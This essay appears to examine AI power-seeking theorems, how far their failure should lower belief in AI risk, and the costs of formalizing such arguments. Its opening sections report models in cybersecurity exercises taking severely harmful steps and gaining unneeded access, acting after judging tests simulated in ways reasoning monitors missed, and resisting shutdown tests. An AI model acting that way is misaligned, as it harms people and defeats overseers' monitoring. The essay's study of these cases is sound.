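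Part of the evidence came from restarting the most worrying incident at points partway through, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, the same model took a severely harmful step about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took that step only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same on real systems.

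The incidents are relevant to the behaviour and quite closely resemble what the informal argument describes. A system with a task acquired access that helped with the task, and gave too little weight to the people it might hurt. But the incidents are poor evidence for the theorem's mechanism. The exercises asked the models to break into something, so the models did not discover power as a means to some unrelated goal, and biased reasoning is very different from an optimal policy. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training. It was assessing its own products, though it has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

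### Errors that do not add up to a plan

Another line of research attacks the mechanism itself. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the fear of misaligned AI assumes that a superintelligent system will be "supercoherent", whereas people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, turned this into a measurement. They gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors in two:

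error = bias² + variance

Roughly, bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and a model whose error comes entirely from scatter scores 1.

On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became less coherent the longer the models reasoned or acted, even across attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger versions of Qwen3 made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In an artificial task where small models learned to imitate an optimizer, bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger.

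Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replied that incoherence in this sense is weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, and a better model has 0.01 and 0.09. The better model makes a hundredth of the error, but its incoherence has risen from 10% to 90%. The scatter in its few remaining errors is no reason to think it couldn't carry out a plan. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors answered that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

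The shutdown tests show another problem with the measure. When Gemini did not comply, it sometimes submitted its answers early, saved its work or inspected the shutdown file. These actions would look inconsistent when compared across runs, although they could all serve the same end.

The paper also argues that optimizers are extremely rare among possible systems of this general kind, so training is unlikely to produce one without considerable effort. This is a counting argument for a reassuring conclusion, and it has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming. The critique points out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces those. It adds that companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that work reliably on long, difficult tasks.

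One commenter on the critique, who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, was quite willing to believe that the first superintelligent system will be a hot mess. But the commenter said that anyone who took this as a good argument against AI risk had probably made a serious mistake. When people live next to an anthill, what the ants want soon stops mattering, however well or badly organized the people are. The commenter found the mistake understandable, because people who argue that AI is dangerous talk so much about coherence.

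The paper is less reassuring about proxies. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously wrong training objective. They worry that when the objective is wrong, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, and they conclude that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking.

### Reasoning back from behaviour

Misbehaviour in a trained system does not confirm the theorem that seemed to predict it, because inferring A from "if A then C" and C is as invalid as denying the antecedent. A model may resist shutdown to finish its maths, or because it treats the shutdown message as a puzzle, without following an optimal policy for anything. But such cases do refute the unstated premise of the disputed inference, that only systems with optimal policies would resist shutdown.

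Good behaviour is hard to interpret too. A system may leave power alone because it doesn't want it, or because it missed the opportunity, expected to fail or suspected a test. A more capable system could notice the opportunity and expect to succeed. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the temptation to seek power is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and none of these tests gave a model such a chance.

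Tests can also leave out the situation in which misalignment would appear. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

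The lower rates in newer models are still evidence that developers can reduce a behaviour once they know about it. That evidence is stronger when the cause of the reduction is known. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is a better reason to expect further improvement than the fall from 80% to 30% alone.

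## Working out how far belief should move

Someone who learns that a risk theorem does not apply to trained systems still has to decide how much less to worry. A short calculation can help, using the probability they previously gave to the worry being sound, the chance that a good theorem exists if it is sound, and the chance that one exists if it is not.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the worry that capable AI systems will seek power at people's expense is sound. She gives a power-seeking theorem a 60% chance of holding under realistic assumptions (ones that trained systems satisfy) if the worry is sound, and a 30% chance if it is not.

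The worry is sound in 300 out of 1,000 such situations, and the theorem holds in 180 of those. The worry is unsound in the other 700, and the theorem holds in 210 of those. If she learns that the theorem holds, she is in one of 390 situations, and the worry is sound in 180 of them, or about 46%. If she learns that it fails, she is in one of the other 610, and the worry is sound in 120 of them, or about 20%.

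### Success and failure have to balance

Before she finds out, she expects to end up at 46% with probability 0.39 and at 20% with probability 0.61, which averages 30%, exactly where she started. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It follows from one line of probability theory:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the worry, E is the discovery that the theorem holds, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The starting belief, P(H), is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not E), so if one is higher than P(H), the other must be lower. Anyone who would have counted a realistic theorem as evidence for the worry must therefore count the theorem's failure as evidence against the worry.

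Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. A defender of the risk argument makes the same mistake by treating each new theorem as confirmation and each refutation as a sign that formal models are too crude. So does a critic who takes a refuted theorem as good news but would have dismissed a sound one as irrelevant mathematics. The people who doubted Turner's model when he told them about its exceptions avoid this mistake only if the model's successes had not impressed them much either.

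Failure lowers belief by the rise that success would have brought, multiplied by the odds of success, so the rise and the fall can differ in size. For the researcher, the fall is about 16 points × 39/61, or 10 points. If she had been nearly sure of the theorem, giving it a 95% chance if the worry is sound and 80% if not, success would have raised her belief only to 34%, while failure would have lowered it to 10%.

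*Updating on Bad Arguments* (2024) considers how far a bad argument should move belief in an ordinary disagreement. The author doubts that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent, and hears a friend, Richard, argue badly that it was. The author should then doubt it a little more, because Richard might have had a good argument and didn't give one. The doubt should grow more if Richard is the world expert than if he usually argues badly. Similarly, a poor theorem from a beginner should lower belief in AI risk only a little, and one from the worry's most able defenders should lower it more.

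### A withdrawn proof and a failed search

Critics of a theorem usually show that one published version makes unrealistic assumptions. To lower the researcher's belief to 20%, they would have to show that no realistic version holds, which they rarely do.

Suppose a reader is 30% confident in a worry about AI risk, then moves to 46% because she thinks a published theorem is realistic. When a critic shows that it isn't, she loses her reason for moving and returns to 30%. The 16-point fall only undoes her earlier rise, though it may feel like evidence against the worry. A colleague who never relied on the theorem has no reason to change his confidence.

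A search that finds no realistic theorem falls somewhere in between. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) points out that not observing something is different from observing its opposite. How much a failure to find a proof means depends on how good the search was. If a search would find a true theorem half the time, finding nothing lowers the researcher's belief from 30% to 26%. If it would succeed only one time in ten, her belief falls to 29%.

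| What the researcher learns | Her belief in the worry |
|---|---|
| A realistic version holds | 46% |
| The version she relied on is unrealistic, which tells her nothing about other versions | 30% |
| A search that would find a true version half the time has found none | 26% |
| No realistic version holds | 20% |

The objection that trained systems are not optimal belongs in the second row, since later attempts to do without optimality have partly succeeded.

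No row of the table gives a probability close to zero. A failed theorem would take the researcher from 30% to below 1% only if failure were more than 42 times as likely when the worry is unsound as when it is sound. That requires a realistic theorem to exist in nearly 98% of the cases where the worry is sound. A critic who treats a failed theorem as answering the worry is therefore assuming that such a theorem almost always exists when the worry is sound, which is the missing "and only if" premise in probabilistic form.

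### Theorems that would hold either way

If the researcher thinks a theorem is 60% likely to hold whether or not the worry is sound, her belief in the worry stays at 30% when she learns whether the theorem holds. The same is true if she replaces the 60% with any other likelihood, as long as it is the same in both cases.

A theorem in pure mathematics usually can't be evidence of danger by itself. The 2021 theorem about Markov decision processes, for example, is true whether or not anyone ever builds a dangerous AI system. The evidence has to come from the bridge claim that real systems resemble the model, which may or may not be true.

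Someone can still learn from a proof if they were unsure whether the informal reasoning would hold up when made precise. Turner said that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof made him slightly more worried, which was reasonable if he had thought the formalization might fail. Readers who already found the result obvious had nothing to learn from it.

Theorists can also choose their assumptions. Theorems about Goodhart's law reach alarming or reassuring conclusions depending on what they assume, so it isn't surprising when someone looking for an alarming theorem finds one. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* sensibly advises estimating how strong a case to expect from such a one-sided search, then adjusting for how much better or worse the actual case is. It also warns against ignoring a valid proof because its author never tried to prove the opposite. In a dispute about AI risk,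 a suspicious reader should accept the proof and look harder at the choice of assumptions.

### More than one route to harm

A worry based on several reasons can still be justified after one of them is refuted. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines an argument that superhuman AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future by rapidly destroying humanity, by gradually accumulating power and resources, or both.

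Suppose that each route has a 20% chance of leading to harm and that the two are independent. The chance of escaping both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the chance of harm is 36%. If a critic shows that the rapid route is impossible, the chance of harm falls to 20%. If the critic only removes a theorem that had raised the estimate for the rapid route from 10% to 20%, the chance of harm falls to 28%.

But the two routes are probably not independent, because both assume that greater intelligence would outweigh other advantages. Grace doubts this. She points out that money, allies and social standing also bring power, and that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them.

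Suppose there is a 25% chance that intelligence is such an overwhelming advantage. If it is, each route has an 80% chance of leading to harm, independently of the other, and if it isn't, neither route is possible. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of harm by at least one of them is now only 24%, because they tend to succeed or fail together. A safeguard that blocks only the rapid route lowers the chance of harm by just 4 points, to 20%. Evidence that halves the probability of the shared assumption lowers the chance of harm to 12%, and refuting the assumption lowers it to zero.

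A defender who lists five arguments may have much less support than five independent arguments would give, because the arguments may overlap. A critic who refutes one of them may have achieved very little if the refuted part is peculiar to that argument, or nearly everything if the others rely on it too.

Arguments that need several premises are more fragile. Every premise in Carlsmith's chain has to be true, so halving the probability of one and leaving the rest unchanged halves the probability of the conclusion. Thorstad adds that the argument from power-seeking is widely regarded as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. The other is the singularity hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate, and he has challenged that too. A reader persuaded by both criticisms cannot rely on either argument to make up for losing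 the other.

### When a large fall is right

The simplest case is someone who relied mainly on the theorem. If they gave the worry a 5% probability before reading the theorem and 40% afterwards, they should return to about 5% once the bridge claim fails.

Belief should also fall a long way if serious attempts to repair the theorem keep failing. Suppose the researcher gives each new attempt the same chances she gave the first one, and treats them as independent. One failure takes her from 30% to 20%, a second to 12% and a third to 7%. But if all three fail because of the same mathematical obstacle, the second and third should lower her belief little further. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* also cautions that people can believe something for good reasons they cannot put into words. This is a fair excuse for a new idea, but it gets weaker the longer able people try to state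 their reasons and fail.

Belief should also fall a long way when the same form of argument leads to conclusions everyone knows are false. Grace applies the case for AI risk to corporations, which pursue goals that don't match humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, they should have taken the future away from us, yet few people consider them an existential danger. Grace allows that there may be good reasons for the difference, for instance that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. But she says the original argument then has to mention those features. Thorstad's examples of Dreamland and the old lady raise a similar problem for counting rewards, as the parallel with memorization does for counting schemers.

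If a form of argument looks just as convincing when its conclusion is false, the fact that somebody can make it is no evidence for the conclusion. Belief should then fall to the level that the other grounds support, which may be a large drop or hardly any. Grace herself still considered existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

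### Who has to prove what

All these calculations need a starting belief, and much of the argument about the burden of proof is about what that belief should be. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His unstated premise is that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* denies this premise, at least for the broader claim that AI could be harmful, and suggests that optimists are picturing one improbable film plot.

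Andreessen's principle is correct about low starting points. The researcher's theorem is twice as likely to hold if the worry is sound as if it isn't, so learning that it holds would raise someone's belief in the worry from 0.1% to only 0.2%. To reach even odds, that person would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the worry is sound as if it isn't, whereas the researcher, who starts at 30%, would need a ratio of only 2.3. But the principle doesn't show that 0.1% is the right place to start.

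Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can set a reliable starting probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the risk, and no reliable theory like the physics used to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament they discuss, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. The theorem's success would raise the first estimate to 5.8% and the second to about 0.8%. The original estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so a theorem of this strength matters much less than whatever caused that difference.

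Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who uses a high probability to argue for restrictions has to justify that probability. Thorstad similarly demands a strong argument for large policy efforts. One reader objected that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim, made with some confidence, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. This is a good objection to their confidence, but it doesn't justify restrictions.

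In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that with stakes this high, we should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Thorstad instead asks for strong support for the claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because someone who thinks the worry is 20% or 30% likely to be right is making neither claim.

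Whether a precaution is worth taking at 20% or 30% depends on costs. Suppose the harm would cost 100 units and a precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%, which includes every row of the researcher's table. If it costs 12 units, it is worth taking only above 24%. Withdrawal of the proof would leave her at 30%, so the 12-unit precaution would still be worth taking, but learning that no realistic version holds would put her below 24%, and it no longer would be. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for expensive measures than for cheap ones.

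The method breaks down if the assumed harm is large enough. At a million units, even a probability of 1 in 10,000 would justify the expensive precaution, and hardly any finding about a theorem could change that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. They are right to distrust such reasoning, although their warning applies less to modest precautions.

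Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever meeting it. They quote California's governor, who vetoed the AI bill that Thorstad mentions, as saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". An absence of disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would have about a 39% chance of surviving nine flights, so nine successes were weak evidence of safety.

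The two camps come closest on policies that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues criticize an article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argue that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks behind it. But in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy*, Bommasani also says he wants policy to help produce evidence faster, so that governments are not left unable to act for lack of it. His article calls for the reporting of AI incidents, for example. A reporting rule that imposes little burden would be worth having whether the right figure is closer to 46% or 20%, and the reports would help people work out which it is.

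## Deciding whether to formalize: credibility gained and lost

Someone deciding whether to formalize a worry about AI as a theorem has to consider its effect on readers as well as its value as evidence. If learning that the theorem holds would raise belief in the worry, learning that it fails must lower it. The effects on readers need not balance in this way. The theorem may reach researchers who would never read a philosophy paper, but years later people may judge the whole worry by it.

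### A hearing among machine-learning researchers

The most concrete gain from formalizing an argument is access to machine-learning conferences. Omohundro presented his argument at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Bostrom published his in a philosophy journal. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper on proxies, the 2021 power-seeking theorem and Turner and Tadepalli's sequel. A proof gives referees something definite to check, but it isn't required. ICLR, another leading conference, accepted Ngo et al.'s *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which argues mostly in words and from other people's experiments.

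It is harder to say whether mathematics persuades the people it reaches. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports a lack of data on which safety arguments experts find most plausible. Many of the experts surveyed had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety in any form.

The closest thing to a test is a pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They asked randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety on scales from 1 to 7. About 28 people rated each one. A series of essays by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt was rated highest, and a talk by Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI was rated lowest. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material aimed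 at a machine-learning audience, which was usually by machine-learning researchers and tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Participants often complained about speculation and asked for empirical evidence.

This is a weak reason to write theorems. None of the eight items was a theorem, and Steinhardt's essays are ordinary prose. Participants wanted empirical evidence, which a proof about ideal agents does not provide. They might find such a proof as speculative as Carlsmith's talk and harder to read.

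The ratings have other problems, many of which readers raised in the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so people may have liked them because there was little to object to. Participants could see who wrote each item and may have favoured people they respected. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anything had changed a participant's mind. The gaps between neighbouring items were also small. Steinhardt's essays averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them, and a talk by Gates averaged 5.4. One reader calculated that this difference would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal.

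The preference for technical material came from the 28. A quick reader could easily attribute it to the roughly 100 people Gates interviewed, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* mentions it straight after describing those interviews.

### Impressed readers and discouraged readers

Mathematics can impress people even when it means nothing. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed this with 200 Americans who had postgraduate degrees. Each rated the quality of two pieces of research from 0 to 100, based on their abstracts. One abstract was about food-sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there, but it raised the rating by 4.7 points on average.

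| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The first row matters most for machine-learning researchers, and it suggests they would not give a theorem much undeserved credit. Philosophers, officials and journalists are more like the people in the lower rows, and are also less able to check whether a theorem's assumptions fit the systems they worry about.

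Eriksson's experiment is only loosely comparable to the case of risk theorems. He recruited people through an online labour market and paid them 50 cents, and most had a master's degree rather than a doctorate. The power-seeking theorem is also real mathematics, and someone can think highly of research without accepting its conclusion. But the experiment grew out of a complaint that applies directly to risk theorems. After moving from pure mathematics into social science, Eriksson found people uncritically treating the properties of a mathematical model as properties of the real world, which is how a bridge claim gets accepted without an argument.

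Other readers avoid papers with many equations. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals in ecology and evolution published in 1998, and checked how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations (95% confidence interval 8% to 43%). Among citations from nontheoretical papers, the reduction was 35%.

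Fawcett and Higginson suggest moving some equations to an appendix, because equations there had no measurable effect. But the estimate for appendices is imprecise, compatible with anything from a 35% fall to a 52% rise. They also warn that a main text without the equations may gloss over a model's assumptions. This is a serious drawback for a risk theorem, because its assumptions are what people later argue about.

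Fawcett and Higginson's study was observational, and the papers full of mathematics may have addressed narrower questions. Machine-learning researchers see equations every day, so the finding probably applies better to readers in policy and philosophy. But even some technical readers found the power-seeking paper hard to read. The commenter who thought of the Pac-Man ghost that moves at random counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in it.

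The two studies are compatible, since Eriksson measured how highly people rate research and Fawcett and Higginson measured how often people use it. The same readers could easily have both reactions to a theorem, thinking better of the worry because a proof exists but never reading the proof. They then wouldn't know which assumptions it needs, and when a critic said that one of those assumptions was false, they couldn't tell how much that mattered.

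### Mistakes that other people can find

A better reason to formalize is that it lets critics find exactly where an argument fails. The same commenter asked which of the theorem's conditions failed for the car on the one-way street, since the car usually does best by driving on, even though that gives up options. Turner could point to the requirement that the outcomes open to the car after waiting be separate from those open to it after driving on. They overlap, because a car that waits at the first stop can still reach all the later ones.

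They also argued about the paper's suggestion that optimal policies tend not to break a vase. The commenter objected that any reward function that favours an intact vase becomes one that favours a broken vase if we swap the two conditions everywhere, so counting reward functions can't show that most goals favour keeping the vase intact. Turner eventually said he had specified the claim too loosely. He meant that most agents will not break the vase immediately, since they can always break it later, and he accepted that they might well break it eventually. Stated only in words, "a capable agent will tend not to break things" could have remained ambiguous between these two claims for years.

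This kind of checking covers the mathematics and how people paraphrase it, but not the bridge claim. In an online discussion about whether people could recognize a good proposal for making AI safe, one participant argued that formalizing an argument is very difficult and doesn't help much, because one still needs an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones people care about. Another replied that recognizing a good formalism, or a good argument against one, is easier than coming up with it. The power-seeking dispute suggests that even recognizing such an argument can be slow. Ngo could target the assumption of optimal policies because Turner had written it down, but his objection was informal, and Turner took some time to agree.

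### When the theorem has to carry the case

Thorstad says that a growing number of theorists turned to these theorems "precisely because" the informal arguments had proved unpersuasive. If so, readers whom the informal arguments never convinced have only the theorem to go on, and once its bridge claim fails they have no reason left to worry.

This account of the history is only partly right. Turner and colleagues did want to clear up a disagreement that discussion had not settled. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected people who already accepted Omohundro's argument to find their theorems trivial, which suggests that they cared about rigour at least as much as about winning over doubters. The versions of the informal argument that Thorstad cites at this point also date from 2021 or later. By then, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had published their theorems, and Turner had been circulating drafts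 of his for about two years. If the theorists were reacting to informal arguments that had failed to persuade, those must have been older versions, such as Omohundro's and Bostrom's.

Readers can treat a theorem as the whole argument even if the theorists didn't intend that. In 2021 the commenter with the random ghost advised people not to cite Turner's paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. The commenter said the title could still give that impression, and that a prominent critic of AI safety arguments seemed to have taken an earlier version as a formalization of the instrumental convergence thesis.

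Turner agreed with the advice but replied that nobody needed to repeat it. He said it had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. Since then he had talked to the critic, made sure the introduction emphasized that the results don't apply to learned policies, and hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall. He thought that at some point an author is hedging too much.

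By then, "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" stated in its conclusion that it did not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and an author can't be responsible for every careless reader. But many people know a paper only from its title and a sentence in somebody else's work, so they never see a caveat in the conclusion. The only caveat in this title is the word "optimal", which most people would take to mean "very good".

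### What the caveats turn into

Official reports have been careful with the theorems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio chaired for a group of governments, attributes the results to mathematical models of "idealised" agents. It adds that most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas real developers have a lot of influence over which goals a system might acquire. (It describes the systems as trained on a random goal, which isn't quite right for the 2021 theorem, since that model contains no training.)

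The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), presents Krakovna and Kramar's model as the main result and cites the 2021 theorem as one of four that are "closely related". It then uses Russell's coffee robot to explain in words why most goals are harder to achieve reliably while an overseer could interfere. It also gives two reasons why the findings "do not directly imply that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice". Some key models wrongly assume that all ways of generalizing from training are equally likely, and many rely on the notion of an AI system's "goals", which researchers can't yet observe directly in general-purpose models.

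This is a good way to cite a theorem, because someone who later hears that Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions are false will already know about the worst of them and will still have the coffee argument to assess. The passage has two flaws. It refers to "sufficiently capable" systems, but most of the theorems assume optimal ones, so it omits the assumption that critics attacked first. It also counts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the closely related results, although the robot in that model has no overseer to evade and only takes resources from whatever its proxy leaves out.

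Other authors leave out more of the detail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Turner's work for "a statistical tendency" by which power-seeking is optimal across a wide range of objectives. "Statistical" suggests that somebody sampled a population of systems, but Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of rewards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also offers experimental evidence. Simulated agents playing hide-and-seek earned points only for hiding or finding one another, but the hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers. This shows, without any theorem, agents learning to control objects that help them win. The result is modest, because the blocks were useful for that one game and not for goals in general.

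Sceptics simplify the argument too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with early attempts to teach apes language. It describes instrumental convergence as the idea that a model can best satisfy whatever objective it has by gathering power and resources, because this maximizes return "averaged over all theoretically possible reward functions". But a high average doesn't show that power is best for every objective, or even for most. In one of the examples in Turner and colleagues' appendix, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal only a third of the time. Omohundro's argument doesn't average over reward functions. A reader who learned about the worry from this description would think it depended on such an average, and would consider it answered once someone pointed out that developers don't choose rewards at random.

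These citations are too few to show how often people get the theorem wrong, but they do show that either side can summarize it carelessly, and that a sceptic's summary can tie the worry to the formalization more tightly than its defenders did.

### Falling for a definition

Formalizing can also mislead the person who does it. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi describes his own experience of this in deconfusion, the work of making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. He came to that work with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and when his verbal arguments failed, he felt drawn back to equations because mathematics looked more like real work.

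Shimi calls the first trap obsessive formalization. A researcher rushes out a makeshift definition and starts studying it, so relieved to be doing proper mathematics again that they can easily fail to check whether the definition fits the concept it was meant to capture. Shimi admits he did this in a post about what it means for a system to be directed at a goal, until a colleague pointed it out. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at applications of the idea, which he later came to think was wrong.

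The second trap is to judge a definition by mathematical standards such as sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi says that an elegant model that loses a crucial detail is worse than a messy one that keeps it, and that researchers rarely need the most general statement possible. Generality can create problems, as it did for the power-seeking theorem. Turner and colleagues covered the rearrangements of every reward function, which avoided the charge of picking a convenient distribution but opened them to Thorstad's objection to counting rearrangements.

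Shimi lists Turner's work on power-seeking among the most interesting recent examples of formal deconfusion, and praises it for needing only simple mathematics. Turner later decided he had been wrong about optimal policies. So even someone writing about the traps of formalization could miss one, which is a reason to doubt that knowing about them is enough to avoid them.

Shimi's remedies are more practical. He advises researchers to put off formalizing for a while, collect examples that do and don't fit the concept, and imagine that the formalization has failed and ask why. They should also build several toy models, preferably ones that contradict one another, so that they can't just settle on the first. Another researcher, John Wentworth, added in the comments that he doesn't expect to understand a concept well from fewer than three different uses of it. Gallow's and Tarsney's models, which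 disagree about whether agents tend to favour survival, are the sort of pair that Shimi recommends. They would have been more useful before the 2021 theorem, but they appeared years after it.

Shimi has no data on how often any of this happens. He also says his advice is likely to harm people with a background in philosophy or social science, because they are already suspicious of formal models and should probably build more of them.

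### Three disputes outside AI

The power-seeking theorems are too recent to show how refuting a model affects a worry over decades, but three older disputes give some idea. In each, scientists or economists based a public claim on a model, and critics found a flaw in the model.

The first case is nuclear winter. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in *Science* that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block most sunlight and cool the land to between −15 and −25°C. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, oceans or seasons. They acknowledged that heat from the oceans would soften the cooling, but Sagan publicized the result and used it to argue for much smaller arsenals. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that they had found much milder cooling with a three-dimensional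 model. They judged the apocalyptic version extremely improbable but still expected serious harm to agriculture.

It was too soon to conclude in 1986 that the worry had been answered. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model with oceans and a full upper atmosphere. They found that sunlight would heat the smoke from a large war and lift it too high for rain to wash it out, and that the planet would cool by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years. The dispute is now about how much soot would get that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found too little soot at those heights to cool the climate much. Robock's group contests that finding. The claim that a large nuclear war could cause severe cooling has survived, although nobody would now use the 1983 model to defend it.

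In 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, known as the "hockey stick". They estimated past temperatures from tree rings and other natural records. The line declines slightly for nine centuries and then rises sharply in the twentieth. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change featured the graph prominently in 2001, together with the claim that 1998 was likely the warmest year of the millennium.

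Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick found a flaw in the statistics. Before combining tree-ring records, Mann and colleagues had measured each one against its twentieth-century average instead of its average over the whole period. This gives extra weight to records that differ in the twentieth century, and it can produce a hockey-stick shape from random noise. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council agreed about the flaw but found that it had little effect on the final graph. The committee had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years, called the claim about the past thousand years plausible, and had less confidence in statements about a single year or decade. In 2008 Mann and colleagues left out tree rings and still found recent warmth unusual for at least 1,300 years. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had high confidence that the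 world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period for at least 2,000 years.

So the main shape survived, but the claim about 1998 lost much of its support. The case that people are warming the planet was never in much danger, because it rests mainly on the physics of greenhouse gases and modern measurements. But the US Congress still held hearings on the hockey stick, and someone who followed them could have thought the whole case depended on tree rings.

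The claim that lost the most credibility was about government debt. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of annual output, and grew by about 3% or 4% when debt was lower. Politicians who wanted to cut spending cited the 90% figure. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula left out five countries, some available years were missing, and each country counted equally in the average regardless of how many years of high debt it had.

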